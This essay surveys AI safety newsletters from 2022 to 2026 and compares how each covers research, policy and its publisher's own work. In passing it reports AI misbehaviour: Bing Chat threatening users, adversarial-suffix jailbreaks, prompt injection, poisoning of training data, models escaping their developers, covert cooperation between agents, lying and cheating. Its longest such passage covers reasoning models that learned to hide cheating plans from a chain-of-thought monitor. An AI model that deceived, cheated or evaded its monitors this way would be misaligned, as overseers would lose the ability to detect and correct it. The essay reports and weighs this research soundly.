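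### What was popular, and what was new that month

Zoe Williams wrote her summaries with support from Rethink Priorities, the research organisation where she worked. She chose popular posts, so forum readers did much of the selection for her, and she reduced each post to a few sentences to save them time. Her early issues still had estimated reading times of 11 to 19 minutes on the forum.

Her entry on a contest planned by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, is typically plain. She reports that the contest will ask about views on AI and run in early 2023. The prizes and judging will differ from those of an earlier competition, but the organisers expect people to be able to adapt their entries easily. She does not comment on whether the contest is a good idea. Such a digest is useful to someone who has missed a week on the forums, but much less useful for finding papers that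 nobody has discussed there, which Apart and Pope both set out to do.

Matthew van der Merwe and Pablo Stafforini covered a wider range of subjects in *Future Matters*, a monthly newsletter on existential risk and longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a moral priority. Besides AI, these subjects included supervolcanoes, nuclear war and space governance. The newsletter's index lists nine issues, numbered #0 to #8. After a break in the autumn of 2022, the two told readers they would return to a monthly schedule, and they published three more issues.

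The last of these, *Future Matters #8* (2023), has 40 summaries, most of them one sentence long, and ten news items. The editors occasionally give opinions. For example, they "highly recommended" a doctoral thesis by Joseph Carlsmith, and thought that an Ezra Klein column on AI risk mattered less for its arguments than for its publication in the *New York Times*.

Van der Merwe and Stafforini give more room to the featured research, which in this issue concerns Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that had threatened users and declared its love for a journalist. They first report that Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, had collected the worst examples under a title calling the chatbot "blatantly, aggressively misaligned". Then they summarise a different reading by Holden Karnofsky, who thought the chatbot was acting out stories from its training text and had not formed dangerous goals. He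 worried instead that companies were racing to release models they barely understood. Van der Merwe and Stafforini do not choose between the two readings, but presenting them together shows readers what the disagreement is about.

Each issue also had an interview, which let the editors question an author. In #8, Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy discussed his research on AI "takeoff", which he measures as the time between AI that can automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can automate all of them. When the editors asked whether those two points had any special significance, Davidson admitted that 20% was "pretty arbitrary". He wanted a figure high enough that AI would already have had an unmistakable effect on the world, but low enough that the most dangerous period would not have begun. He added that if automation took 20 or 30 years to reach 20%, it might look like ordinary technological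 progress, and the starting point would then mean little. Davidson was himself explaining a weakness that Shah might have raised in an opinion.

### Pope's opinions

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, deliberately spent less effort on explanation than Shah had. He copied each paper's abstract and added a passage headed "My opinion", hoping this would let him publish every week. He wanted to tell researchers about existing papers that might help their own work, especially papers little known in alignment circles. He nearly kept to the weekly schedule for his first four roundups, which he published on 10, 19 and 28 September and 10 October 2022.

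The first roundup covers ten papers. Some of its opinions are only a sentence or two long, while others connect the papers to earlier work, including work they may contradict, which abstracts seldom mention. One paper used methods from statistical physics to study the networks that training finds. Pope noted that it contradicted an earlier paper by Mingard and colleagues, who had argued that training gives much the same result as sampling random networks until one fits the data. According to the newer paper, training finds rare solutions that work much better on unfamiliar data than the ones random sampling would find.

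Later roundups each covered a single theme. Pope's *QAPR 4* (2022) is about inductive biases, the factors that make a training process more likely to produce some kinds of model than others. It came out late because he kept finding more papers, and it includes 16 instead of the usual nine or so.

Pope's fifth roundup, in 2023, is about grokking. A network learning simple arithmetic may first memorise its training examples and then, after much more training, begin to get unseen examples right. Pope wrote that he had been "way too excited" about this as a small model of how networks learn to generalise. He was thinking of two papers, one showing that different training settings could remove the delay altogether, and another suggesting that grokking is rare in image recognition because researchers have already tuned the training for those tasks so carefully. Pope concluded that grokking probably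 results from a moderately bad training setup. The developers of a very advanced system would presumably use a good setup, so he doubted that they would learn much from findings about grokking.

Pope was harder on a paper that tried to unify grokking with double descent, in which a model's errors on new data fall, rise and fall again as the model grows. He found it "somewhat dubious". Its main new result was that grokking can occur as models get larger, which he thought might only reflect the well-known tendency of larger models to learn faster and generalise better in the same number of training steps. The paper's explanation was that a network learns different patterns at different speeds. Pope objected that this gave no reason why some patterns are faster to learn, and compared it to explaining that bricks fall because it is in their nature.

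Apart's style is plain by comparison. The first entry in #28 reports a proof by Wolf, Wies and colleagues that if a language model has any chance of producing bad output, some prompt will trigger it. The better aligned the model is, the longer the prompt has to be. The summary explains a surprising result clearly, but it refers readers to the paper for details without saying what else the proof assumes or whether real models meet those assumptions. The issue was titled "Large language models might always be slightly misaligned" on Substack, a claim that depended on a proof Apart had not assessed for its readers.

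Shah would probably have kept a remark like "somewhat dubious" out of his public edition. Pope published it, and one of the paper's authors replied in the comments, so the public exchange did what Shah had relied on private conversation to do. The author broadly agreed with the roundup and accepted the point about larger models, but thought nothing in the paper contradicted it. The author explained that the paper discussed speeds of learning to show that grokking and double descent were the same kind of thing, much as one might generalise from falling bricks and falling rocks to falling objects. The author promised to check whether the paper needed edits.

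Readers also questioned Pope's own claims. He had written that he could "fully avoid grokking" in his experiments. When a commenter asked whether the network had generalised without a delay or not at all, Pope confirmed that it had not generalised. Under the first roundup, another reader thought people were making too much of a paper Pope had praised, on how language models store facts and how to edit them. The reader wrote that the edits probably did not carry over to synonyms and that the facts seemed to be spread over several layers of the network. Pope agreed that the editing method was not directly very useful, but said he valued the paper for confirming the account it gave of how models store facts.

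Daniel Paleka, an AI safety researcher, gave his judgements in far fewer words. In *List of AI safety newsletters and other resources*, Lizka (2023) described his digest as summaries of news and research that came out every month or two. Paleka introduced *February 2023 safety news* (2023) as a better version of his monthly Twitter thread. Its first entry is about prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text that a language model will read. Paleka notes that the attack becomes a real danger when the user does not control everything the model sees, for instance when the model can use other software. That remark would be enough for specialists, but a newcomer would have to read the paper.

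### How each one ended

Van der Merwe and Stafforini paused Future Matters on 21 March 2023, after a year, to reflect on the project and decide its direction. They planned to explain their thoughts in a separate post. Their index lists no later issues.

Kran had promised not to leave readers guessing about whether the newsletter would continue, but Apart's #28 ends with an invitation to subscribe and no sign that it is the last issue. In early June 2023, Jakub Kraus commented under Lizka's list that Apart's newsletter "might be on hiatus".

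Williams stopped on 17 May 2023 because she had taken a new job at Rethink Priorities, managing research on AI governance and strategy. She expected a break of four to six months while the organisation looked for someone to take over, but in 2026 Reletter still listed her notice as the newest item.

Pope's roundups had already stopped once, after October 2022. He restarted them in 2023 with support from Cavendish Labs and a Lightspeed grant, and aimed to publish at least two more by the end of that summer. The only newer post on his Alignment Forum page is an essay on whether future AI systems will scheme against people.

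Paleka kept writing a newsletter, but by late 2025 it consisted of essays on subjects such as AI forecasting, according to Reletter's page for *Daniel Paleka's Newsletter*. In one, he wrote that he had published 34 posts during his PhD and that his life and work were "genuinely better for it".

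## The Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter, from 2023

In April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Center for AI Safety started the AI Safety Newsletter. The center already had a digest for researchers, the ML Safety Newsletter, and intended the new one for anyone who wanted to follow the subject. Many issues open with the words "No technical background required".

An issue usually has two or three stories, each a few minutes long, followed by a list of links. Headlines in 2023 often named three or four subjects. A few issues in 2025 had only one story, including #57, on a New York bill to regulate advanced AI, and #61, on GPT-5. By the end of that year, the writers were sorting the links into government, industry and civil society. The podcast edition, a narrated reading of the issue, runs about six to twenty minutes.

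The Center published 28 issues of the AI Safety Newsletter in the last nine months of 2023, 17 in 2024, 22 in 2025 and 19 in 2026 up to 24 November. The newsletter's site map shows no gaps in the early years, although in 2025 the writers numbered two issues 63 and none 64. Hendrycks has shared the byline of most issues, but the main writer has changed several times. Aidan O'Gara wrote many of the early ones. Corin Katzke took over in 2024 and left for law school in the autumn of 2025. Nick Stockton replaced him, and by June 2026 Laura Hiscott was the main writer.

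### An issue from 2023 and one from 2026

Issue #17 of the AI Safety Newsletter, from 1 August 2023, has three stories. In the podcast edition, the story about research takes about five and a half minutes, the one about companies a little over two and the one about Congress nearly seven.

The research story is about breaking the guardrails meant to stop language models from explaining, for example, how to create a pandemic pathogen. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Center had found a way to automatically generate "adversarial suffixes", strings of words and characters added to a request to make the model answer when it should refuse. They found these strings by studying models that anyone can download, such as Meta's LLaMA 2, but the strings also worked on other companies' models.

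The writers explained the attack without jargon and called existing safety controls "almost useless" against it. A newcomer could understand the result and see why it mattered. But the Center had helped do the research, so readers got an assessment from an organization involved in the work, not from an outsider.

The second story covers leading AI companies' announcement of an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and the third covers a Senate hearing on AI oversight. Less than four months after the newsletter launched, news took up more than 60% of an issue that opened with a research paper.

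Issue #74, from 3 June 2026, leads with Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI. Hiscott links to the encyclical, an earlier Vatican text, commentators' posts and articles in the *Guardian* and *Politico*. She reports that the Pope accepts the technology but warns about unemployment, autonomous weapons, misinformation and the concentration of power. He does not mention superintelligence or the threat of extinction, though a Church document of January 2025 had discussed both. Most of the opinions in the story come from other people. One critic thought the encyclical "dodges" hard questions about machines that surpass human intelligence, and others objected that the Vatican had invited a co-founder of Anthropic to speak at its presentation.

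Issue #74 of the AI Safety Newsletter next covers a paper on "AI betrayal" by the Center. The paper argues that hostile governments, companies or individuals will try to turn AI systems against the people who use them. For instance, a saboteur could post text with hidden patterns online, which developers would then unknowingly collect as training data. Hiscott explains that developers need so much of the internet for training that they cannot reliably filter out every poisoned sample. If governments and companies know this, the paper argues, they may hesitate to use AI for high-stakes work or to let it do their research, and this fear of betrayal could slow a reckless race.

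Hiscott says in her first sentence that the paper is from the Center, and she connects it to *Superintelligence Strategy*, an earlier Center paper on how states might deter each other from building superintelligence. She quotes no critics, though she had quoted several when covering the Pope. She also doesn't raise the obvious objection that a developer afraid of falling behind may accept the risk of sabotage and deploy the system anyway.

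Hiscott covers research better in her third story, about an OpenAI model that disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerned how many pairs in a set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, which Hiscott explains in two sentences. She notes that #68 had reported AI solutions to other open problems, which experts considered fairly obscure, and then quotes the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who called the new result "the first really clear example" of AI solving a well-known open problem. Gowers had the expertise to judge, and a lay reader can see from his comparison what had changed since February.

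The issue's introduction lists stories on a new ethical framework for relationships with AI, on politics and on Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The last two match the headline of #73, so someone probably forgot to replace the old text.

### Counting the headlines

The table below sorts issues by the first subject in the headline, to check whether the newsletter drifted from research into news. Research means a paper, benchmark, experiment or other research result. Policy means an action by governments, courts or voters, or an attempt to influence them. Company covers products, spending, corporate structure and staff. Incident means a case in which an AI system behaved dangerously or someone used one to do harm. Other covers everything else, including general risks, public statements and the Center's annual reviews.

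| Year | Issues counted | Research | Policy | Company | Incident | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 24 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| 2024 | 17 | 2 | 11 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2025 | 22 | 6 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 2026, to 24 November | 19 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Total | 82 | 13 | 35 | 14 | 7 | 13 |

The count leaves out four issues from 2023: #1, which has no subject in its headline, and #10, #11 and #15, which are missing from the EA Forum's list of the AI Safety Newsletter. Even if all three missing issues led with research, only 7 of that year's 27 issues would have done so.

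The research headlines are those of #6, #13, #17, #18, #32, #33, #48, #49, #52, #65, #66, #72 and the second #63, which announced a new definition of artificial general intelligence. Some of these classifications are debatable. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the subject of #49, is a paper about policy, so that issue could count as policy. Issue #53, about an open letter that asked two state attorneys general to block OpenAI's restructuring, counts as company here but could also be policy. Moving either would barely change the totals.

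Research led 13 of the 82 issues, or about 16%, and never led much more than a quarter in any year. Policy led 43%. The AI Safety Newsletter was mostly news from the start, so it did not give up research for news. Its feed describes it as "The latest news on AI Safety".

The kind of news changed between 2023 and 2026. In 2023 a third of the headlines fell under "other", and several of those just named a danger, such as "Disinformation" or "Rogue AIs". Six incidents led issues in 2026, including the one in #78 of the AI Safety Newsletter, "Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic". Before then, the only incident to lead an issue was ChaosGPT, a bot that somebody had told to destroy humanity.

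None of the AI Safety Newsletter's twelve headlines from #75 (mid-June 2026) to #86 (late November) names a paper, though some of the subtitles on its website mention research. Issue #80 covered two technical reports on an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and #82 covered a benchmark of how readily models cheat.

Headlines can mislead about an issue's contents. According to the podcast notes, which list the stories in order, the first subject in the headline is not the first story in five of the 52 issues from #17 to #68. The headline of #33 starts with a reassessment of AI and biological weapons, but the issue opens with AI start-ups looking for rich backers. The reassessment comes fourth, though at seven minutes it is the longest story. In #20 the order is reversed, with the spread of language models first in the headline and a paper on AI deception first in the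 issue. Counting by first story instead of headline would lower the research total from 13 to 12.

The larger problem with counting headlines is that it misses research covered further down. Issue #40 leads with California legislation but also covers a paper on whether safety benchmarks measure safety at all. Excluding annual reviews, 5 of the 11 issues from August to December 2023 have at least one main story that is clearly about a paper, benchmark or experiment, as do 5 of 16 in 2024 and 8 of 22 in 2025. The newsletter therefore covered research regularly but not dependably. From May to September 2025, the writers published ten issues in a row without such a story.

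In 2024 the newsletter also ran explainers, which gave newcomers some of the background they needed to follow the news. Issue #36 included a chapter on catastrophic risks, and later issues had pieces on safety engineering, machine ethics and complex systems.

### The Center's own work

The Center describes its work as research, field-building (training and supporting new researchers) and advocacy, and all three appear in its newsletter. Of the 52 issues from #17 to #68, ten lead with something the Center produced or helped to produce. Two of these are annual reviews, one announces AI Frontiers, a site for expert commentary, and the other seven are research. The Center therefore contributed to the work behind at least seven of the newsletter's 13 research headlines, including at least five of the six in 2025, the best year for research in the table.

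The writers are usually open about this. In issue #48 of the AI Safety Newsletter, they say they will "explore two recent papers from CAIS", and in #51 they note that Katzke, who was also writing the newsletter, wrote one of the AI Frontiers articles it recommends. But disclosure does not give readers a second opinion. According to #48, the first paper it covers challenges the common view that language models are passive tools, "showing that LLMs exhibit coherent and structured value systems". A reader without a technical background cannot easily tell whether the experiments show that or only suggest it.

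Two of the Center's methods drew closer scrutiny on LessWrong. In March 2024, issue #32 presented WMDP, a set of more than 4,000 multiple-choice questions that the Center made with the company Scale AI. The questions measure how much a model knows that would help someone build biological, chemical or cyber weapons. The writers said the benchmark "creates a path forward" for developers to remove such knowledge by "unlearning", and the WMDP paper included a method for doing so.

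A few months later, in an exchange with critics, Hendrycks (posting as Dan H) described the method more modestly. After testing it for another month, he thought it was "just doing a bit of unlearning". It destroyed some information the model needed to use the knowledge, but that information could be recovered, so the method did not wipe the knowledge completely.

The other argument was about circuit breakers, a technique covered in #38 that interrupts a model when it starts to produce something harmful. A critic on LessWrong doubted that in a fair comparison it would beat a probe, a simple detector that reads a model's internal activity. Hendrycks answered that his team had thought of trying a probe but "didn't get around to it", and that one might perform about as well. He still thought the critics were underrating a large advance. He added that his team had found a way past the defence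 by hand after about a week of trying, and had never claimed that there were no others.

In its review of 2024, the Center called the same work "breakthrough research" and reported that breaking a model protected in this way had taken 20,000 attempts. That description may well be fair, but Shah or one of his contributors would have looked for a missing comparison with a simpler method, and here a forum commenter had to ask about it.

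Readers of the newsletter itself rarely asked such questions. By April 2024, the EA Forum's copies of 29 issues had 19 comments in total, and no issue had more than three. On the newsletter's own site, the issues from September to November 2026 each drew two to eight comments.

The Center also had a stake in some of the legislation it reported on. SB 1047 was a California bill that would have required developers to test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities and take steps against catastrophic risks. The writers first described the bill in #31 and reported the arguments of supporters and opponents in #40. In #42, they covered Governor Gavin Newsom's veto, disclosing that the CAIS Action Fund, the Center's advocacy arm, had co-sponsored the bill before giving his reasons for rejecting it.

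The Center's preference for regulation is clearest in the headline of #36, "Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient". This opinion fits the Center's stated belief that reducing AI risk "requires research and regulation", but the writers also had evidence for it. Four weeks earlier, they had reported in #34 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given the UK's AI Safety Institute access to models before release, despite a commitment to do so. When 16 companies made new promises in Seoul, the writers could compare them with this recent failure, much as Shah had compared a new paper with an older one. The Center's writers were more willing to judge governments and companies in this way than research, and when they did, their conclusions tended to support what the Center was campaigning for.

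### Whether safety needs a news digest

The best reason to have such a newsletter is that much of what matters to AI safety no longer comes out as papers. When Shah began in 2018, people could mostly only argue about whether an advanced AI system would try to escape from its developers. In August 2026 the Center's writers led with internal models escaping from two companies, and two weeks later with OpenAI agents that had covertly cooperated before carrying out cyberattacks. Anyone who waited for finished research on these cases would have been badly out of date. Legislators also vote when a bill comes up, whether or not the public has understood it.

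The writers can also explain a law as carefully as Shah explained an experiment. Issue #38 covers a Supreme Court decision in a case that was not about AI. Since 1984, courts had accepted a federal agency's interpretation of an ambiguous law as long as it was reasonable, a rule known as the Chevron doctrine. This let agencies use their technical expertise to apply old laws to new technology. The Court abolished the rule, and the writers explain why that would make it harder for agencies to regulate AI without new legislation.

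The writers also assess company announcements rather than simply repeating them. In #54 Katzke and Hendrycks reported OpenAI's claim that its revised restructuring plan would keep the non-profit in control, and noted that the plan was "light on specifics". In #61 they judged GPT-5 the best model in most respects but "not a step-change improvement", even over OpenAI's own recent models.

The GPT-5 issue also shows the main weakness of a news digest. GPT-5 was its only story, although the writers thought the model was a modest advance. Companies and governments choose when to release a model or publish a plan, so they also choose much of what a digest that follows events will cover. A slow argument about whether a safety method works is easy to postpone because it isn't tied to a date.

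News also goes out of date quickly. In June 2026, #75 led with the US government's restrictions on Anthropic's model Fable, and less than three weeks later #76 led with their removal. The first story may still interest a historian, but a good explanation of an experiment remains useful to anyone working on the same problem. It helps that the writers followed some stories over several issues, including SB 1047 and its weaker successor, SB 53, but a reader who joins late still has to piece the sequence together.

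The lack of criticism matters more in a newsletter for the general public than in one for specialists. An ML researcher who reads an overconfident summary can open the paper and check the experiments. The Center's intended readers mostly can't, so they depend on the writer to tell them how far to trust a result. The best entries do this, as when Hiscott quoted Gowers. The writers have tended to leave out outside opinions when covering the Center's own papers, where such opinions would be most useful.

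Other news and policy digests differ in their focus and affiliations. Jack Clark, who started Import AI in 2016 and later co-founded Anthropic, summarises research papers and comments on why they matter, which makes his newsletter more like Shah's than the Center's is. He is also part of the industry he writes about. In #34, the Center's writers quoted him on why Anthropic had released Claude 3 without testing by the UK institute. He said that testing before release was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Transformer, founded by the journalist Shakeel Hashim, concentrates on the politics of AI and does its own reporting. The EU AI Act Newsletter covers a single law in far more detail than a general digest could. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Like the Center, it campaigns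 for regulation as well as reporting on it.

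## Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly roundups on LessWrong, from 2023

Zvi Mowshowitz started a numbered weekly post about AI in February 2023, two months before the Center for AI Safety launched its newsletter. He writes it alone on his own site, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, and crossposts it to LessWrong. He is a former professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering, not an AI researcher, and many LessWrong readers knew him for his weekly reports on Covid. By 3 December 2026 he had reached number 197, which is nearly one issue a week and 24 more issues than Shah published.

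The series began just after Microsoft released Bing Chat, the erratic chatbot also known as Sydney. In *AI #1*, Mowshowitz explained that he had a browser window full of tabs about the chatbot, which he turned into a roundup of that story and the week's other AI news. He wanted people who had never read LessWrong to be able to follow it. For the worst examples of the chatbot's behaviour, he sent readers to Evan Hubinger's collection, which Future Matters also covered.

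In his opening notes to *AI #1*, Mowshowitz warned that he would sometimes state beliefs without explaining or defending them, though he hoped to make clear how confident he was. He told readers who wanted depth to look elsewhere, and told everyone to "do your own thinking". He postponed the question of what readers could do about AI risk, beyond not making it worse.

### Thirty sections in one week

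An issue begins with a few paragraphs on the main events of the week, followed by a contents list with a one-line description or joke for each section. Many headings return every week. "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility" collects everyday uses people have found for AI, and the next section, "Language Models Don't Offer Mundane Utility", collects failures. "The Quest for Sane Regulations" covers policy. "Aligning a Smarter Than Human Intelligence is Difficult" comes near the end, shortly before the jokes.

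*AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026) came out on 5 November and has 30 sections. The table sorts them by their descriptions in the contents list.

| Main subject | Sections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of AI and effects on work, school and culture | 7 | 23% |
| Comment on other people's arguments | 6 | 20% |
| Company news | 5 | 17% |
| Research | 3 | 10% |
| Policy | 2 | 7% |
| Security | 2 | 7% |
| Other | 5 | 17% |

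The three research sections are about a benchmark for materials science, a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can usefully edit a language model's weights, and OpenAI's monitoring. Some classifications are debatable. For example, a section on a model that was able to compromise the Firefox browser is counted here as security but could be research. Sections vary in length, so the table shows the range of subjects better than the space each one gets.

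Mowshowitz builds many entries out of other people's posts. In the section on failures, about 120 of the 190 words are quotations from five people on X. He asks why so many companies still don't use AI and leaves the answer to the people he quotes. Ryan Petersen, who runs the logistics company Flexport, describes a European firm that blamed German workers' councils, and two others reply that adoption is still at an early stage.

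The benchmark section starts the same way, with a post by Bryan Cheong, who wrote half the benchmark and was "bewildered by how performant" the models already were. Cheong knows the tasks well, but he is not an outside judge of them, and his post doesn't explain how the answers were scored. Shah would have made those details the main part of the entry.

Mowshowitz already used this basic layout, with everyday uses first, in *AI #38* (November 2023). After the introduction and contents list, its first seven headings cover useful and useless applications, GPT-4, image generation, deepfakes, criminals with AI, and jobs. Four of the seven were still in use in #193, three years later.

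The material under the headings had changed. In #38, the section on criminals, "A Bad Guy With an AI", discussed whether designs for chemical weapons were worth fearing. By the autumn of 2026, Mowshowitz had a regular section on actual break-ins, "The Hackening", which in #193 included the theft of billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

The series had also become harder for newcomers to follow. One section of #193 is called "Against Against Sura", and another is called "[Artificial Intelligence]" and described as "Nothing will stand up to superintelligence". Regular readers presumably got the jokes, but someone who had never read LessWrong, the reader Mowshowitz had in mind for the first issue, would not know what either section was about.

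### Separate posts for the largest stories

In *AI #38*, Mowshowitz listed a paper on deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well only to avoid correction, among the week's highlights. Two years later, in *AI #144*, he postponed discussing an Anthropic paper on how to "inoculate" models so that bad behaviour learned on a narrow task does not spread. He wrote that it "deserves full attention" and that he had not had the chance to give it that.

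Mowshowitz now gives the largest stories their own posts and links to them in the introduction to the weekly issue. *AI #192* (Mowshowitz, 2026) linked to posts on Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, tensions in the company's conduct, a new Google model's safety documents and the wave of hacking. Two weeks later, *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, 2026) linked to four more, on the system card for Claude Fable 5.2 (the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model), a report on how fast AI research is accelerating, a finding that GPT-6 Astra underperformed on safety research tasks, and a scandal at Nvidia. Three of the four were about technical reports, so someone who read only the weekly issues would underestimate his coverage of research.

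In one of these posts, *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) used the extra room to bring together responses to the report on accelerating research from METR, which tests what AI systems can do. Many people were revising their forecasts because of the report, and he gathered new ones from the AI Futures Project, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and others, and included a section on the sceptics. He reported that Paul Christiano, whose hopes Shah had questioned in *AN #80*, now saw a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months and wanted a pause. Readers could compare these responses to the same evidence more easily than if they had been spread across separate entries in successive weeks.

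Mowshowitz seems to postpone subjects much more often than he rejects them. He split the roundup in two one week in February 2026, and *AI #156 Part 2* still put off five subjects, including three companies' new models and Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War. Shah had kept his newsletter manageable by covering a smaller share of the literature. Mowshowitz instead writes more posts, which leaves readers to do more of the selecting.

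### Sources, hours and money

Mowshowitz sometimes asks readers for material in advance. In *AI #153*, he announced that he would cover an essay by Anthropic's chief executive on Friday, a Chinese model on Monday and coding agents on Tuesday, and invited readers to post their reactions beforehand so he could consider including them. He often waits to assess new models until people have used them. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, he called the early feedback "unpromising" in *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) but put off his assessment until the next week. He then concluded that Astra was more intelligent but had become less useful in many ways, and he mostly kept using Claude Opus 5.5.

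Mowshowitz gave the fullest account of his routine in an August 2026 interview on Nathan Labenz's podcast, *The Cognitive Revolution*. According to the notes for the episode, *Pick Your Poison*, he writes five or more long posts a week. He has a language model check each finished post for typos, mistaken reasoning, facts to verify and points it disagrees with. He thinks this improves the posts, though they take longer. He stopped using one model because half the errors it reported with 99% confidence were not errors. He would not let a model write the posts even if it could, because he works out what he thinks by writing.

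This was a change from what he had said about a year after GPT-4's release. In *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, an interview on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said his work was so unusual that language models would help him much less than they helped the average office worker.

Mowshowitz takes the Sabbath off from Friday evening, but his schedule leaves little slack. In *AI #170*, he wrote that he had posted five times a week for many months, using quiet spells to cover side topics or subjects other than AI. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that he had returned to "the full seven-day schedule" after a few days' holiday that November and was still behind.

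Mowshowitz has also worked as a recommender, advising on which non-profits should receive grants, and shares what he learns in a yearly post. On Thanksgiving 2026, Mowshowitz (2026) gave thanks in *AI #196* that people trusted him to distribute "remarkably large amounts of money". A week later he mentioned that he is a recommender for Lightcone Commons, which serves donors too busy to choose for themselves. He is open about this work, but it gives his opinions more weight than a newsletter writer's usually have, because an organisation he criticises might later hope for a grant on his advice.

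### Verdicts before explanations

Mowshowitz puts his strongest criticism in his headings, whereas Shah kept his out of the public edition of his newsletter. The second part of #156 has a section called "A Very Bad Paper", about a Nick Bostrom paper that Mowshowitz found "highly disappointing". In the week of #193, he answered a Scott Alexander essay in a separate post, describing it as "deeply confused" in the title, then added further responses in the weekly issue.

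He is just as blunt about the Center for AI Safety. In #197 he reported that a paper from the Center proposed to "neutralize" AI systems so that nobody would have grounds to claim they deserved rights. He called this "an extremely terrible and mistaken approach", arguing that it would severely damage both capabilities and alignment and set AI systems and people against each other. He said anyone who didn't want AI systems that might deserve rights should consider not building them. Subscribers to the Center's own newsletter had rarely read such outside criticism of its papers.

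Mowshowitz put off his full coverage of the paper until the following week, so his readers learned that he thought the proposal was terrible before they learned what neutralizing a system would involve or how the Center had argued for it. Shah expected to think better of most papers he disliked once he had talked to their authors. If something similar is true of Mowshowitz, a week's delay between the verdict and the analysis is risky, because readers may have settled on an opinion by then.

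He made a more serious mistake of this kind in the Nvidia story. In #194 he called a woman linked to the company's chief executive a Chinese spy, without qualification. In #195 he wrote that "technically we need to say alleged", but the allegation had been no better established the week before.

At his best, Mowshowitz explains a named opponent's reasoning and then rebuts it. Labenz told him in the August interview that David Dalrymple, a researcher known as Davidad, had cut his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from about 70% to under 5%. Dalrymple theorized that training a model on written principles makes it good, while heavy use of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, makes it bad. He expected customers to push developers towards the first method.

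Mowshowitz replied that he had hopes for written principles too, but that Claude, which Anthropic trains in this way, had behaved badly enough to count as a failed test. He also did not believe in a plan that required every developer to adopt the better technique. He doubted that customers would force developers to adopt it, since people had loved GPT-4o for its flattery and had kept using o3 even though it lied to them, because it was the best reasoning model they could get.

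He also objected to the arithmetic, saying that if the chance of alignment is 95%, the chance of doom is at least 5% and may be much higher. Even superintelligent systems that did exactly what their owners meant would compete for resources, he argued, and people who could not keep up might lose control of the world. He assumed that every failure of alignment means doom, which Dalrymple might dispute. But Dalrymple's estimate does seem to leave out the step from obedient systems to a good outcome.

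Mowshowitz can also be careful with experiments. One paper the roundups discussed found that training models to deny being conscious also made them less willing to attribute minds to animals. He called the result preliminary because the researchers had used small open models, and he wanted someone to repeat the experiment on larger ones. He still found it believable, since a model learns about all these kinds of minds from the same text, where ideas about them are linked. His comment took only a few sentences and, like Shah's opinions, gave a limitation, a useful further test and a reason to expect the result.

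### "The Most Forbidden Technique"

Mowshowitz made his best-known attempt to turn research into a rule in March 2025, after OpenAI published a study of reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. A model that plans to cheat at a task will often write the plan in its chain of thought, where a second model can detect it. When the researchers penalised a model during training for writing out such plans, it learned to leave them out but continued to cheat.

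In "The Most Forbidden Technique", Mowshowitz argued that developers should judge and train a model only on its final output, and never train it on what they find by inspecting how it reached that output. If developers penalise whatever a tool for detecting bad intentions finds, a model can improve its score by giving up the intentions or by hiding them from the tool, and the training rewards both equally. The more they train against the tool, the less they can trust it when it finds nothing. Longterm Wiki's entry *Zvi Mowshowitz* describes the post as turning one paper on monitoring into a broader safety principle.

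The principle is broader than the evidence, because OpenAI had tested what happens to written reasoning, while Mowshowitz extended the rule to every technique for interpreting a model, including those that read its internal activity directly. Training may change what a model writes much more easily than how its network represents a plan, so the rule might be too strict for some tools. He would reply that developers can't risk finding out by ruining the tools they depend on. That is a reasonable argument for caution, but it doesn't show that the training would always fail.

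Eliezer Yudkowsky had already given the same warning in his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from AI, and Mowshowitz had written a post about that list before he started the weekly series. OpenAI's researchers had also advised developers against heavy training on the chain of thought. Mowshowitz added a general statement of the idea and a memorable name, which other LessWrong writers adopted as shorthand for the position.

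It is harder to tell whether the post changed what developers do. When OpenAI later trained GPT-5 to confess its own violations, its researchers kept that training separate from the training on behaviour, as the rule suggests. But they could have got the idea from their own company's paper. The worry was also widely shared, so developers could have acted on it without being influenced by the post.

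### Changes of mind

Mowshowitz devoted a section of *AI #170*, from about the end of May 2026, to correcting his reading of a text on AI by the Pope, which he wrote that he had "centrally misunderstood". He had taken it as a call to change people's incentives through law and regulation, because that seemed to him the obvious way to achieve what the Pope wanted. Others told him that the Pope was asking individuals to ignore their incentives and do the right thing. Mowshowitz liked the text no better after the correction, and still complained that it left out artificial general intelligence and the risk of extinction.

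Mowshowitz made the mistake partly by reading hastily and partly by filling a gap in the argument with what he would have meant himself. Shah had noticed a similar tendency in himself, and he sometimes sent drafts to the people he was summarising. Mowshowitz instead relies on readers to point out his errors after he publishes.

Mowshowitz has revised his expectations about the pace of AI more than once. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said that since GPT-4's release, around the time of his fourth issue, useful products had progressed more slowly than he would have predicted. But models had become better at programming than he expected, and their code had caused fewer problems. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom*, GPT-5 and AI's gold medals in the International Mathematical Olympiad led him to lengthen his timelines modestly in the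 summer of 2025, even though both were in line with the trend. By #195, he thought that AI able to do all remote work, or to overthrow governments, might arrive within a year if trends continued, though he added that it might not.

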